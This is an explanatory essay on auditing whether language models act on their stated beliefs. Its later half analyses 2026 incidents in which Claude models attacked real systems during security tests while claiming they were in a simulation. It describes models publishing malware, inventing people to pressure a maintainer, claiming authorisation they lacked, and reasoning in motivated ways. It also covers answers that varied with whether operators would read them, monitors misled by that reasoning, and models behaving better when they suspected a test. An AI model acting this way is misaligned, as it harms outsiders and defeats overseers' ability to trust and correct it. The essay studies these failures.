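| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair on average, but the discrepancies vary widely between tasks. On heart disease, adding the action improved predictions by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1, both more than in the invented example above. By contrast, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning formally failed on diabetes even though its actions improved the predictions by 0.00%. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies of illness didn't make any failing combination pass, which is unsurprising because relabelling the numbers can't add information.

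On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and six were consistent with either a small rise or none. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed, and its result of −0.011 was barely below zero. Llama's choices on the crying task rose more steeply with its stated probabilities than those of any other combination, but this combination also had the most leftover information in the first test. A model's decisions can evidently follow its stated probabilities closely and still depend on a lot of information that those probabilities leave out.

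Llama's stated probabilities also depended on the wording of the question. They typically moved by 0.22 when the prompt added that squared error would determine the score, compared with about 0.10 when the same question was repeated. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the added wording made no more difference than repeating the question.

### A model that halves its estimates

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves, on the cases tested, exactly like some near-rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. They also prove that no stricter test is possible for someone who sees only the model's answers and knows nothing about its utilities. But a model could behave this way without holding those beliefs, and Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it.

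Suppose a model always reports half of its real credence, such as 0.4 when its credence is 0.8. If it acted sensibly on its real credences, it would still pass both tests, because halving loses no information and keeps the patients in the same order. The model would seem to act on very small risks, but an auditor who doesn't know its losses could attribute that to a high loss for missed illness.

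Passing the test also does not show that the decisions are belief-guided, meaning that they would have changed had the belief been different. The model might derive the number and the diagnosis separately from the patient's description, and the two might happen to agree. Ruling this out requires changing the belief and checking whether the decision changes with it.

Passing both tests also doesn't show that the model's belief is well founded. A model could take its probability from the last two digits of the patient's record number and diagnose accordingly. It would pass both tests if those digits were unrelated to illness.

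### One belief behind sixteen answers

Failing the first test doesn't prove that a model lacks beliefs, either. The second invented model might have a credence of 0.5 for half of its patients and 0.1 for the rest, and diagnose them accordingly, but misreport both credences as 0.3. One belief about each patient would then explain its behaviour very well, even though its reports are inaccurate.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this possibility on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5. They treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reveals imperfectly. They use 500 cases each from screening for chronic kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. A model answers 16 questions about each case, some asking how probable something is and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then infer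 the hidden number from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models this works well. When a model answered two cases differently, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, a single stated probability also did over 90% as well as all the other answers combined.

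Smolin and Wilder also repeated the first test with the inferred belief in place of the stated one. Violations averaged below 5% for highly capable models. This figure isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the earlier study, because the measure, the tasks and most of the models differ. The test is also easier to pass, because the inferred belief already reflects the decision being tested. Still, the result supports the view that some of the earlier failures came from noise in the models' stated beliefs.

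Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments can help detect a model that halves its estimates. They told models when to act in three equivalent ways. The prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%, say that missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless screening, or offer a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold in all three versions, while weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. A model that halved its estimates would appear to act at 5% when told to act at 10%, so GPT-5.6 Terra probably doesn't do this, at least in these tasks.

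Different runs of the same model can also reach different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Eliciting the belief and the decision in separate conversations stops the first answer from influencing the second, but the belief that the auditor records may not be the one the model had when it decided.

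### Belief error and choice error

We need to know what probability the evidence supports to detect the model that reads its probabilities off record numbers. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which this probability is known and the prompt states the losses. They could then measure how far a decision falls short and split the shortfall into two parts.

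Let $a$ be the option the model chose, $a_c$ the best option according to its elicited belief, and $a_e$ the best option according to the evidence. With $E_e$ for the expected loss given the evidence, as before,

$$\underbrace{E_e(a)-E_e(a_e)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{E_e(a_c)-E_e(a_e)}_{\text{belief error}}+\underbrace{E_e(a)-E_e(a_c)}_{\text{choice error}}.$$

Belief error and choice error add up to the excess loss by the evidence. In the treatment example, A's 30 is all belief error and B's 30 is all choice error. C's total of zero is a belief error of 30 plus a choice error of −30. A negative choice error means the model chose better than its stated belief implied, possibly because it used a better belief than the one it reported.

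In the main benchmark, each prompt contained a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome. The model had to state the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in separate conversations, choose a label under nine different sets of costs. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors. These are some of the average losses with five features, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Because of rounding, they don't always add up exactly.

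| Model and reasoning setting | Total | Belief error | Choice error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning mainly improved GPT-5.5's choices, since its stated probabilities were about as good without reasoning. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave the model its own stated probabilities without the data and asked it only to choose. It picked the option its belief implied every time with medium reasoning but only 88% of the time without reasoning, so without reasoning it probably does have trouble applying the costs. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest total in the table despite a fairly large belief error, so an auditor who looked only at its stated probabilities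 would underrate its decisions.

The split requires a correct probability to compare with, and even in this artificial task, that probability is debatable. The outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompts didn't say so. Ten combinations have exactly two of the five features, and they share 50 past cases, so only about five cases match any one combination exactly. A model could estimate the probability from those five or notice the pattern and use all 50. When Sun and colleagues took the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer, the average total loss across models fell by 25%, and the loss for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to roughly zero.

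Whether GPT-5.5 made any mistake therefore depends on which reading the evidence supports, which is the dispute over uniqueness again. Using 50 cases seems statistically better than using five, provided the pattern is clear enough to trust. But someone who expects particular combinations of features to matter has a reason to stick with exact matches. Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) addresses a related problem in experiments on people. It argues that if a study conveys the underlying probabilities only through a sample of cases, it should compare participants with what a rational person could work out from that sample. This is fairer than expecting them to know the true probabilities, but it doesn't settle how a rational person would generalise from five cases.

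Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on either beliefs or decisions. In a task about issuing hail warnings, rewarding accurate probabilities reduced the belief error by 0.125. Total loss fell by 0.111 when the model could see the probability it had just stated, but by only 0.024 when it made its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding good decisions reduced total loss by 0.184 but the belief error by only 0.020. Training a medical model only on its decisions may therefore improve those decisions while leaving its stated probabilities with very little power to explain them.

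### Whose belief did the auditor record?

A low rate of agreement between beliefs and actions means little unless we know whose beliefs they are. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, recorded 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, in which three players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. Actions matched the recorded beliefs only about 21% of the time. By comparison, if one player has died, someone voting at random among the seven others would choose the top suspect in the recorded beliefs about 14% of the time.

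But a separate program, not the language model playing the game, produced these beliefs, updating them by fixed rules after each claim, vote or death. The rules use only what the player could see, so the recorded beliefs resemble a rough estimate of what the player's evidence supports. A model that ignores them may be making a mistake, but it isn't failing to act on its own beliefs.

Gao and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as an error. A player might ignore a useful record and harm its own side, override a weak record because of something said in the discussion, or depart from the record on purpose. For instance, a werewolf knows who its fellow werewolves are and has good reason not to vote against them. The 21% figure includes all three kinds of mismatch, and they leave sorting them on a large scale to future work.

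Showing players the record seemed to affect who won. In a comparison of 200 paired games, the side hunting the werewolves won 39% of the time when players saw the record and 20.5% when they didn't. Oddly, the hunters gained more when only the werewolves could see the record than when only the hunters could. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that better beliefs caused the extra wins.

Smolin and Wilder also used Werewolf and found that capable models' decisions were quite predictable from beliefs inferred from the models' own answers. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the source of the beliefs probably explains much of the difference in results.

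### Auditing without the right answer

Hospitals rarely know the probability that a patient's evidence supports, which limits the use of Sun and colleagues' split outside artificial tasks. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) propose a way to audit a model's written reasoning without a correct answer to compare it with. A second language model, from a different family, scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 on four questions: whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the reasoning covers alternatives, and whether claims about causes rest on more than correlations.

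The first two scores roughly match the distinction between coherence and responding to evidence. Tim, who believes that he is Superman and can therefore fly, would do well on logic and badly on evidence. Chang and Geng also combine the four scores into one, which makes it easy to decide automatically when to ask for another attempt. But separate scores are better for finding out what went wrong, because a model that reasons well from invented facts needs a different remedy from one that misreads accurate facts.

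In one experiment, models attempted 500 school maths problems with a confident but wrong hint from the user. Some worked out the right answer in their written steps and then gave the wrong one from the hint. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2% with the hints and recovered to 96.6% after an audit, although the auditor never saw the correct answers. The auditor could find this mismatch just by comparing the steps with the conclusion, but the error would be harder to find if a model left its doubts about the hint out of its steps.

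The results also depended on which model was the judge. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed good at telling sound criticism from unsound, but GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, rated it as often simply giving in. Forceful criticism made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers more often without making it more accurate overall. The models tested are several generations old, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to current ones, but any audit by another model will inherit some of that model's blind spots.

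### If the rationale didn't cause the decision

RAudit assumes that written reasoning is worth auditing. The usual objection is that a model may reach its decision in some other way and write a plausible justification afterwards. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for this objection, including experiments in which changing a model's written reasoning had limited effect on its answer.

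Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that auditors may still examine a rationale. They adopt an account of accountability in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, and the forum judges the explanation. The forum can't see the actor's inner workings, whether the actor is a person or a program. They treat the AI system as a stand-in for an actor, without claiming that it is morally responsible, and think that even a rationale written afterwards reveals which norms the system prioritizes.

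Researchers trained three small models on either ordinary rules of fairness or reversed, self-interested versions of them, then gave the models dilemmas such as whether to tell someone about a partner's secret debts. Those trained on the reversed rules gave more self-interested justifications, so the rationales did carry traces of the training data. A developer could use these traces to find the source of a bad norm, whether or not the rationale caused the action.

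The argument is much weaker for explaining a particular decision. Nguyen and colleagues themselves report that models' actions and rationales diverged. The models trained on reversed rules also used safety language, such as "setting boundaries", to justify keeping things from people. An auditor who took such phrases at face value would credit the models with a concern for safety that their training had undermined. People also justify their actions in misleading ways, but a court can cross-examine a director and compare the answers with emails and minutes, whereas a model questioned about its rationale may just write another one.

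Yuan and colleagues give a better reason to audit the reasoning of agents, which are models that take many steps in a row. An agent stores its reasoning in memory and relies on it later, so an unsupported claim that made no difference to the first action may determine the tenth. Before the agent acts, their system therefore checks whether each step is supported by the evidence accessible at that point. This applies a substantive standard, based on possessed evidence, to the reasoning instead of the final choice. It can find faults like Doctor D's, which a check of the choice alone would miss.

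Researchers can partly test whether a rationale caused a decision. They can edit the reasoning and rerun the model, as was done with Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation. They can also look for a pattern across many decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses choices between pairs of profiles with four attributes each, and examines whether a model's explanation has any connection with the pattern of its choices. For example, if a model's explanation for choosing a candidate was experience, but its choices hardly changed when the candidates' experience did, the explanation would be wrong even if it sounded sensible.

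This affects what a hospital should repair. Suppose a model withholds treatment and writes that the illness was improbable, but gives a probability of 0.5 whenever asked. Patients can fairly object to the written reason, because the hospital gave it to them as the justification. But the engineers shouldn't retrain the model's probability estimates based on that sentence, since the model may have Doctor B's fault rather than Doctor A's.

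## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. Two of them wrote in their reasoning as they did so that everything around them was simulated. If we take that reasoning at face value, these two models were honest but mistaken, like Officer W80. Anthropic, which develops Claude, first described the incidents in roughly this way, but changed its assessment within six weeks.

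The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the prompts set no limits on where to search. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one outside company's systems. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. In the worst run, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

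### From a reasonable mistake to a biased one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its task. The paper said the false statement about internet access had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. On this account, the models met both standards, because their evidence supported the belief and they acted sensibly on it. But the paper also said that Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths regardless of what it believed, and that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising a real system.

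The July view has some merit. The models had been told in the prompt that nothing outside was reachable, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of the test.

By 31 August, Anthropic suspected the models of motivated reasoning and of being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It still held the set-up partly responsible, and advised testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is good advice because an instruction applies even if the internet is reachable, whereas a false claim may leave it unclear what the model should do.

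Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. It also conceded that the July account had made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models' own words could not establish whether they believed what they wrote, whether the belief guided their decisions, whether the evidence supported it, or whether they had done enough to check it.

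### What Mythos 5 believed

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. If it believed it was in a simulation, it meets the procedural standard, just as Clifford's shipowner does when he orders his ship to sail.

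Models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions, so Anthropic's researchers also stopped copies of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure later settled at around 60%, then fell to about 15% by the 250th of the run's 1,881 actions, and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the software. Meanwhile, Mythos 5 was finding more signs that the systems were real. The shipowner also started with doubts and became confident without learning anything reassuring.

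Lost text may explain part of the decline. When a run becomes too long for a model to handle, software replaces the earlier text with a summary, and any doubts the summary omits are no longer part of the evidence the model possesses. The answers fell to nearly zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. But the steep drop to 15% came hundreds of actions before the first summary, so lost text can't explain that drop.

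The answers were also inconsistent. Suppose that abandoning the exercise means a loss of 1 and attacking a real outsider means a loss of 100. Going ahead is then better only if the probability that the target is real is below 1%. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, it gave 5%, so with these losses, going ahead was a mistake by its own estimate. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

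It did add that its next step was not the harmful one and that it would stop if it saw signs of a real service. But in 56% of the cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm, asking why it was continuing likewise made it withdraw the admission and insist that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27%, compared with 13% otherwise). The probability that a system is real doesn't depend on who reads the answer, so at least some of the answers didn't accurately report what the model believed. Anthropic considers the effect small. It also found that rewording the follow-up questions changed the answers, which makes any single percentage hard to interpret.

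Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its testimony. One tool turns that activity into a written description. For 44 of 234 actions at which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. Another tool showed slightly more activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when Mythos 5 called the environment simulated than in comparable text.

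The first tool's output is sometimes made up. The tool described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only paraphrase the text, because Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its actions were harmless. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, and it seems too weak to show that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth.

### Seventy-nine per cent and one per cent

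To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, the researchers showed each output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence returned by its actions as real only about 1% of the time, described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and didn't address the question the other 27%.

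The two figures measure slightly different things, because the researchers asked the copies for a verdict on every output, while nobody asked Mythos 5 for one during the run. Leaving out the 27% makes little difference, because when Mythos 5 took a view, it read the evidence as real less than 2% of the time.

A better defence is that the copies had not seen the prompt. Someone with good reason to think they are in a simulation should read an ambiguous sign differently from someone with no idea where they are. Suppose the prompt justified a probability of 0.99 that everything was simulated, and each sign was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the internet is real would then be about 0.04 after one sign and about 0.91 after five independent ones. The prompt could therefore excuse Mythos 5 for dismissing the first few signs, but not for dismissing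 hundreds.

But the outputs were not independent, because a sufficiently faithful copy of the internet would produce all of them. Mythos 5 did write that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", but this hypothesis was improbable to begin with. The prompt described an exercise without internet access, and once something that behaved like the whole internet appeared, a configuration error was a much simpler explanation than a replica with working payment services. Mythos 5 also treated signs that the internet was real as proof of the simulation's quality. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors. Its belief therefore failed the substantive standard well before it did any harm.

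The model also did not run systematic tests of whether its surroundings were real. Its growing confidence would have made checking seem less worthwhile, as with the overconfident doctor who declined a test.

### Would a different belief have changed the decision?

Researchers can test whether a belief guided a decision by editing the record of a run, restarting the model from that point and comparing what it does.

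Anthropic's researchers added either stronger signs that the target was real or signs that it was fake, then restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

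When the researchers added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The belief may still have guided the decision before then, because an error in a credence, or a correction to it, changes a choice only if it moves the credence across the threshold. Suppose Mythos 5 gave strangers' losses so little weight that its threshold was 0.5 instead of 0.01. Signs that raised its credence from 0.05 to 0.3 would then have changed what it wrote but not what it did, while the outright statement would have changed both. On this reading, the belief did guide the decision, and the fault lay in what Mythos 5 cared about. The decision would meet the procedural standard, which takes aims as given, and this is a good reason not to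 use that standard alone to judge something that can hurt outsiders.

Another experiment suggests that low concern for strangers isn't the whole explanation. The researchers added a user's reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns, though the reminder was still just as valid. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models. The effect may be closer to forgetfulness than to disregard, but in either case the decision depended on something besides beliefs and aims.

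These experiments are limited because the added text may look artificial and, in the longer replays, another model has to invent the outside systems' responses. The replays also begin partway through, with the model's earlier misconduct already in the transcript, so they may partly measure a tendency to continue in the same way. Comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because this tendency affects both versions.

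### A model that tested its belief

The internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then assumed that neighbouring systems were other competitors' targets and broke into one.

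It had therefore gathered evidence, as Elster's third condition requires, and that evidence was more mixed than Mythos 5's. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public resource was missing and some replies seemed to arrive too fast. The model judged 31% of the evidence to be real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate copy judged 66% to be real. This gap is smaller than the one for Mythos 5, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question. When the researchers replayed that period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its mistake was not a fluke.

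When asked whether it had been biased, the model conceded at least part of the charge every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and said that the internet was real. These concessions are less impressive because the question was leading. It included the claim that the model had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away the contrary signs.

The July account had praised this model because it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic later restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The July account's cautious optimism about newer models had rested largely on one run, which is weak evidence.

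How bad the 5.5% is depends on whether every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. If so, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If instead a model that carries on at first nearly always carries on later, most runs would never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The decision to stop seems to have been guided by the model's beliefs. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped, and when they began it with a statement that the situation was simulated, it never did. These statements may have worked as hints about what to do next rather than by changing the model's belief, and even a neutral opening raised the rate of stopping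 to 14%. But the effect of the company's name doesn't depend on this method.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The original run had not offered this option. They restarted the model from the point where its target had just disappeared, and it gave up within four turns in every replay. A model that is trying to finish its task and cannot quit always has a reason to believe that the next target is allowed.

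A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, shows that a model needs a working way to abandon an exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so was broken. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine that it took to be part of the exercise.

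### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was on the real internet and not in a simulation. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions it said that the company was real. But in 75% of answers it wrongly said that it was authorised to access the company's system, and in the rest it was unsure.

When the researchers asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. If attacking an unconnected company has a loss of 100 and giving up has a loss of 1, going ahead has an expected loss of 25. Opus 4.7 therefore fails the procedural standard on its own stated probabilities, unless it gave the company's losses very little weight. When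 asked about authorisation, it answered "yes", which concealed a doubt that should have been enough to stop it.

Opus 4.7 had two reasons to think the company's site was part of the exercise: the company's name matched the fictional one, and the site was reachable. The prompt said there was no internet access, and if that was right, anything Opus 4.7 could reach must have belonged to the exercise. But once it had recognised a real company's public website, it had reason to think the prompt was wrong, so being able to reach the site no longer showed that the site was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 seldom noticed this, and its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

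Anthropic edited the record to find out which belief mattered. The table shows the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company.

| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to get past access controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
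| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no clear difference, as one would expect if Opus 4.7 already believed it. Notices about permission made a large difference, which suggests that its decision depended on believing it had permission. That is reassuring about its motives, but it did little to check whether it had permission, which is a serious fault.

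The experiment can't fully separate the effect of believing that access is forbidden from the effect of being told to stay out. The operator's note is an instruction, so a model might obey it without any view about who owned the system. A cleaner test would add a neutral fact, such as a letter in which the company says it had never heard of the exercise.

When the researchers later asked who exactly had authorised it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. This confession also deserves some caution, because the question again suggested the answer. But it shows that Opus 4.7 could have corrected its belief without new information, by asking itself the same question.

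### Sixteen corrections and a warning

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

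AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and its list of contributing causes doesn't include a false statement that access was off. The excuse Anthropic gave in July is therefore much weaker here. AISI did find that some prompts wrongly led the agent to think the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without this fault.

In August, AISI said it had mixed evidence about what the agent had believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined the question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of the run from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

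With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. With all 16 plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

If the answers reflect what Mythos 5 believed while it was acting, it has the fault of Doctor B, who believes the right thing and doesn't act on it. If its reasoning during the attack is the better guide, it has Doctor A's fault, since it often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. A third possibility is that in many runs the question of whether anyone would get hurt never came up, since the models that attacked considered real-world harm at all in only 11% to 57% of their runs. A person in that state has no relevant belief to which the procedural standard could apply, and most people would call them thoughtless.

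Järviniemi and colleagues found the gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. But when they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

### Motive or habit

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers. But human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, and a clue that is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated should leave the odds unchanged. Other arguments were circular. For example, the argument that responsible testers would never require an attack on a stranger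 assumes that testers had required this attack.

All of the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers infer that the reasoning was motivated, meaning that Mythos 5 reached whatever conclusion would let it finish its task acceptably. This is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. Anthropic points out that models do much of their training in simulated environments and may therefore tend to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, which would produce the same one-sided mistakes even in a model with nothing to gain from them.

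The copies had the same training and judged 79% of the outputs to be real, which is evidence against a general habit. But they had seen neither the prompt nor the task, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the bias. Researchers could separate the two by giving copies the prompt and the evidence but no task to finish.

A training experiment favours the motive explanation. Anthropic left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In these exercises, a model might face an impossible task and earn a reward only for accepting failure. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, while a version trained on a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8. The exercises Anthropic describes teach a model to respect limits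 and give up, not to tell real systems from simulated ones, so it is hard to see why they would help if the model only had a habit of assuming simulations. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a single root cause.

Biased reasoning also affects supervision. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, reviewed records of the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the written reasoning, which convinced it that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. When it saw the actions alone, it flagged nothing. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises an alarm.

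### When the test really is a simulation

Newer Claude models did better. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs across 100 simulated scenarios, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic used a broader definition of severe harm in its own simulations and recorded rates of 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

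Anthropic's September assessment suggests that better training explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations still disagreed about this in October, when they published analyses of the AISI incident, though both had found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested.

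METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review Anthropic's incidents and is also receiving AISI's records. Neither Anthropic's September assessment nor the report by Järviniemi and colleagues includes any findings from METR.

These follow-up experiments were all simulated, so a model that said its surroundings were simulated was right. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying this, so it is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. Because the models were right about their surroundings, they did nothing wrong by the fact-relative standard.

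The substantive standard is instead whether the evidence in the test supported the belief. If the invented websites were clumsy or the messages read like a language model's, the evidence supported the belief, and the model's behaviour is less worrying. If the model relied on the maintainer's instruction file, its belief was true by luck, and the same reasoning would lead it to attack a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, which was ordinary work.
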